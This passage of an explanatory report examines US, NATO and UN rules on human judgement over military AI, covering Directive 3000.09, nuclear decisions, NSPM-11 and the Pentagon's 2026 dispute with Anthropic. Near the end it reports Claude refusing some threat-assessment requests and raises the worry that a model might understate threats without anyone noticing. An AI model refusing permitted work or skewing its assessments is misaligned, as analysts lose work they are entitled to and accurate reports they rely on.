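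President Trump probably ended that rule on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the memorandum behind the framework "and associated guidance", but did not name the framework. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *SI Ethics* page lists a framework with almost the same title, so the agencies may still use it, or the page may be out of date. The new memorandum requires testing, but its public text has no clause on machine-written analysis. It ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex within 90 days, and either could contain such a clause.

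Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the change as a move toward caution, while Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from prioritizing caution to prioritizing speed. The second description fits the review of analysis better, because the memorandum removed a specific safeguard and postponed its replacement.

### Rules for the weapon

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, 2023) is the main American rule on autonomy in weapons. It requires that weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot. For most weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, three senior officials must approve development and three must approve use in the field, though the deputy secretary of defense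 can waive this requirement in urgent cases.

Some defensive weapons need no such approval, including supervised systems that protect bases or ships against sudden or massive attacks. Patriot in its automatic mode seems to fit this description. These systems must still pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and their displays must be easy for trained operators to understand.

The directive covers only weapons. It allows a weapon to find, identify and rank targets, and to time the shot, without senior approval, as long as an operator selects the target. An operator can therefore meet this condition by selecting an aircraft solely because a program has classified it as hostile.

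The directive also defines error narrowly. It is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. The general's strike on the exercising brigade would not count as one, because he meant to hit it.

NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 text remains the best guide.

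### Rules for nuclear decisions

The 2024 framework banned agencies from removing the human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* reported that no agency could obtain a waiver. The word "informing" extended the ban to the warnings that reach a president, including the kind Petrov had to judge in 1983. The Biden administration's 2022 review of nuclear policy used the same wording, but later presidents can change such policies.

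NSPM-11 has no public clause on nuclear weapons, but a narrower commitment remains in law, which a presidential memorandum cannot repeal. In the defence act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping also affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both statements concern the decision or its execution, so a president could comply with them while ordering a launch based on a computer's false warning that an officer had passed on without examining it.

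### NATO and the United Nations

NATO's rules are broader and less specific. In 2021 its defence ministers adopted six principles of responsible use that apply to AI in defence generally, so they cover analysts' software as well as weapons. The principles call for clear human responsibility and for applications that people can understand and trace, including by reviewing methods and sources. Members decide who reviews what, and when.

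In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life. In 2025 it adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in the command and communication systems for nuclear weapons, which carry warnings as well as orders. Neither resolution is legally binding. The law of war already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but it sets no comparable procedure for checking a judgement about what an enemy intends to do.

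### Programs that fall between the rules

How much a program is checked depends on where it is used. The table shows how the American rules apply to four cases. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted AI principles that commit it, in general terms, to judgement and care, traceable methods and testing.

| What the machine does | Main rule | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Writes an intelligence report that the brigade will attack | Directive 203 | Sources, likelihood and alternatives |
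| Gives an army staff the same conclusion through planning software | Pentagon AI principles | Appropriate judgement and care, and testing |
| Labels an aircraft hostile for an operator who then fires | Directive 3000.09 | Realistic tests, clear displays and trained operators |
| Selects and attacks targets on its own | Directive 3000.09 | The same, usually with senior approval before development and before use |

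Official rules cover analysis as well as the use of force. The table shows a demand for senior approval only for weapons, but Directive 203 sets detailed rules for analysis and is stricter than 3000.09 about how people should reason. Protection is weakest in the second row, where software that neither produces intelligence reports nor fires weapons can give a commander a ready-made conclusion. AI/ENCOA, the Army's scoring program of the 1980s, would belong there.

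Limited evidence suggests that the Pentagon does not always follow its general AI guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its staff surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including tools for surveillance and tactical decisions. Four said that their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's 2021 guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The ten projects were a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

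CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring more of it under the weapons rules. In a June letter, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire caused by tools that recommend targets, as well as by weapons. Neither the proposal nor the letter covers a program that only estimates whether a neighbour is about to invade.

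### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A prominent dispute in 2026 about human judgement also concerned the last step, the use of lethal force. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025, and that September it insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which blocked contractors from using Claude in their defence work.

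Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon argued that commanders could not plan around a tool that might refuse a lawful task. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so "all lawful uses" could include them. The Pentagon also maintains that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two sides therefore disagreed less about present practice than about whether the supplier should set the limit through its contract or the government should set it through policies it can later change.

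Neither of Anthropic's limits prevented the Pentagon from using Claude to judge a foreign enemy's intentions, but the model's own refusals did affect that work. According to *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative column in PJ Media, the court record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments and intercepted material about violence. A refusal can delay an analyst but is at least visible, whereas the analyst might never notice if a model's training led it to understate a threat. Any company's model could have this problem.

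Courts have ruled differently on designations made under two laws. On 27 August, a federal court in California struck down the designation made under a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage government systems, and issued a permanent injunction. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a second law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product.

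The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but held that motive did not matter under this law. The dissenting judge thought her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, before the court had announced a decision, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work but does not bar the rest of the government from using it. The cases concern procurement law and free speech, so they will probably not settle how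 much human judgement a military AI system needs.

### The argument from speed

In a targeting doctrine that it approved in April 2026 but did not publish, the Pentagon made the official case for less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine's forecast that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the report, adds that, according to the doctrine, algorithms can analyse far more intelligence than people can, and do it far faster.

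Some adversaries may already use weapons that attack without human review. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Investigators found a computer chip and cameras in the drone but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian commanders concluded that it had flown and attacked on its own.

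The need for speed is a good argument against human review when missiles are in the air, and Directive 3000.09 already makes an exception for that case. The argument is much weaker when the task is to judge a government's intentions. If a program predicts an invasion ten days ahead, an hour's review takes less than half of one per cent of that time.

The volume of data does not rule out review either, because a reviewer can start with the alarms. Suppose a program processes 50,000 reports a day and raises 20 alarms, each based on six reports. Checking those 120 reports at five minutes each takes ten hours, a day's work for two people. These checks would not reveal attacks the program missed, so the reviewers would also need to sample the reports that raised no alarm.

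Acting faster can also help an enemy who plants false evidence. Homeland Security Newswire notes that camouflage and electronic warfare can distort what an AI system observes. Gallego warned that foreign governments could deliberately trigger incidents by manipulating systems the Pentagon had fielded in haste. According to Mail.ru, the targeting doctrine cautions against relying too heavily on AI results without human control.

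Human review by one side can reduce the risk of accidental war even if the other side has none. Suppose two rival states each have a warning program with a 1 per cent chance every month of a false alarm serious enough to start a war, and that these chances are independent. If both act without review, the chance of an accidental war within ten years is 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 91 per cent. If one state adds reviewers who catch nine false alarms in ten, the chance falls to about 73 per cent, and if both do, to about 21 per cent. These figures exclude the harm from reviewing a real warning too slowly, which could be decisive for a state whose forces an enemy could destroy within minutes.
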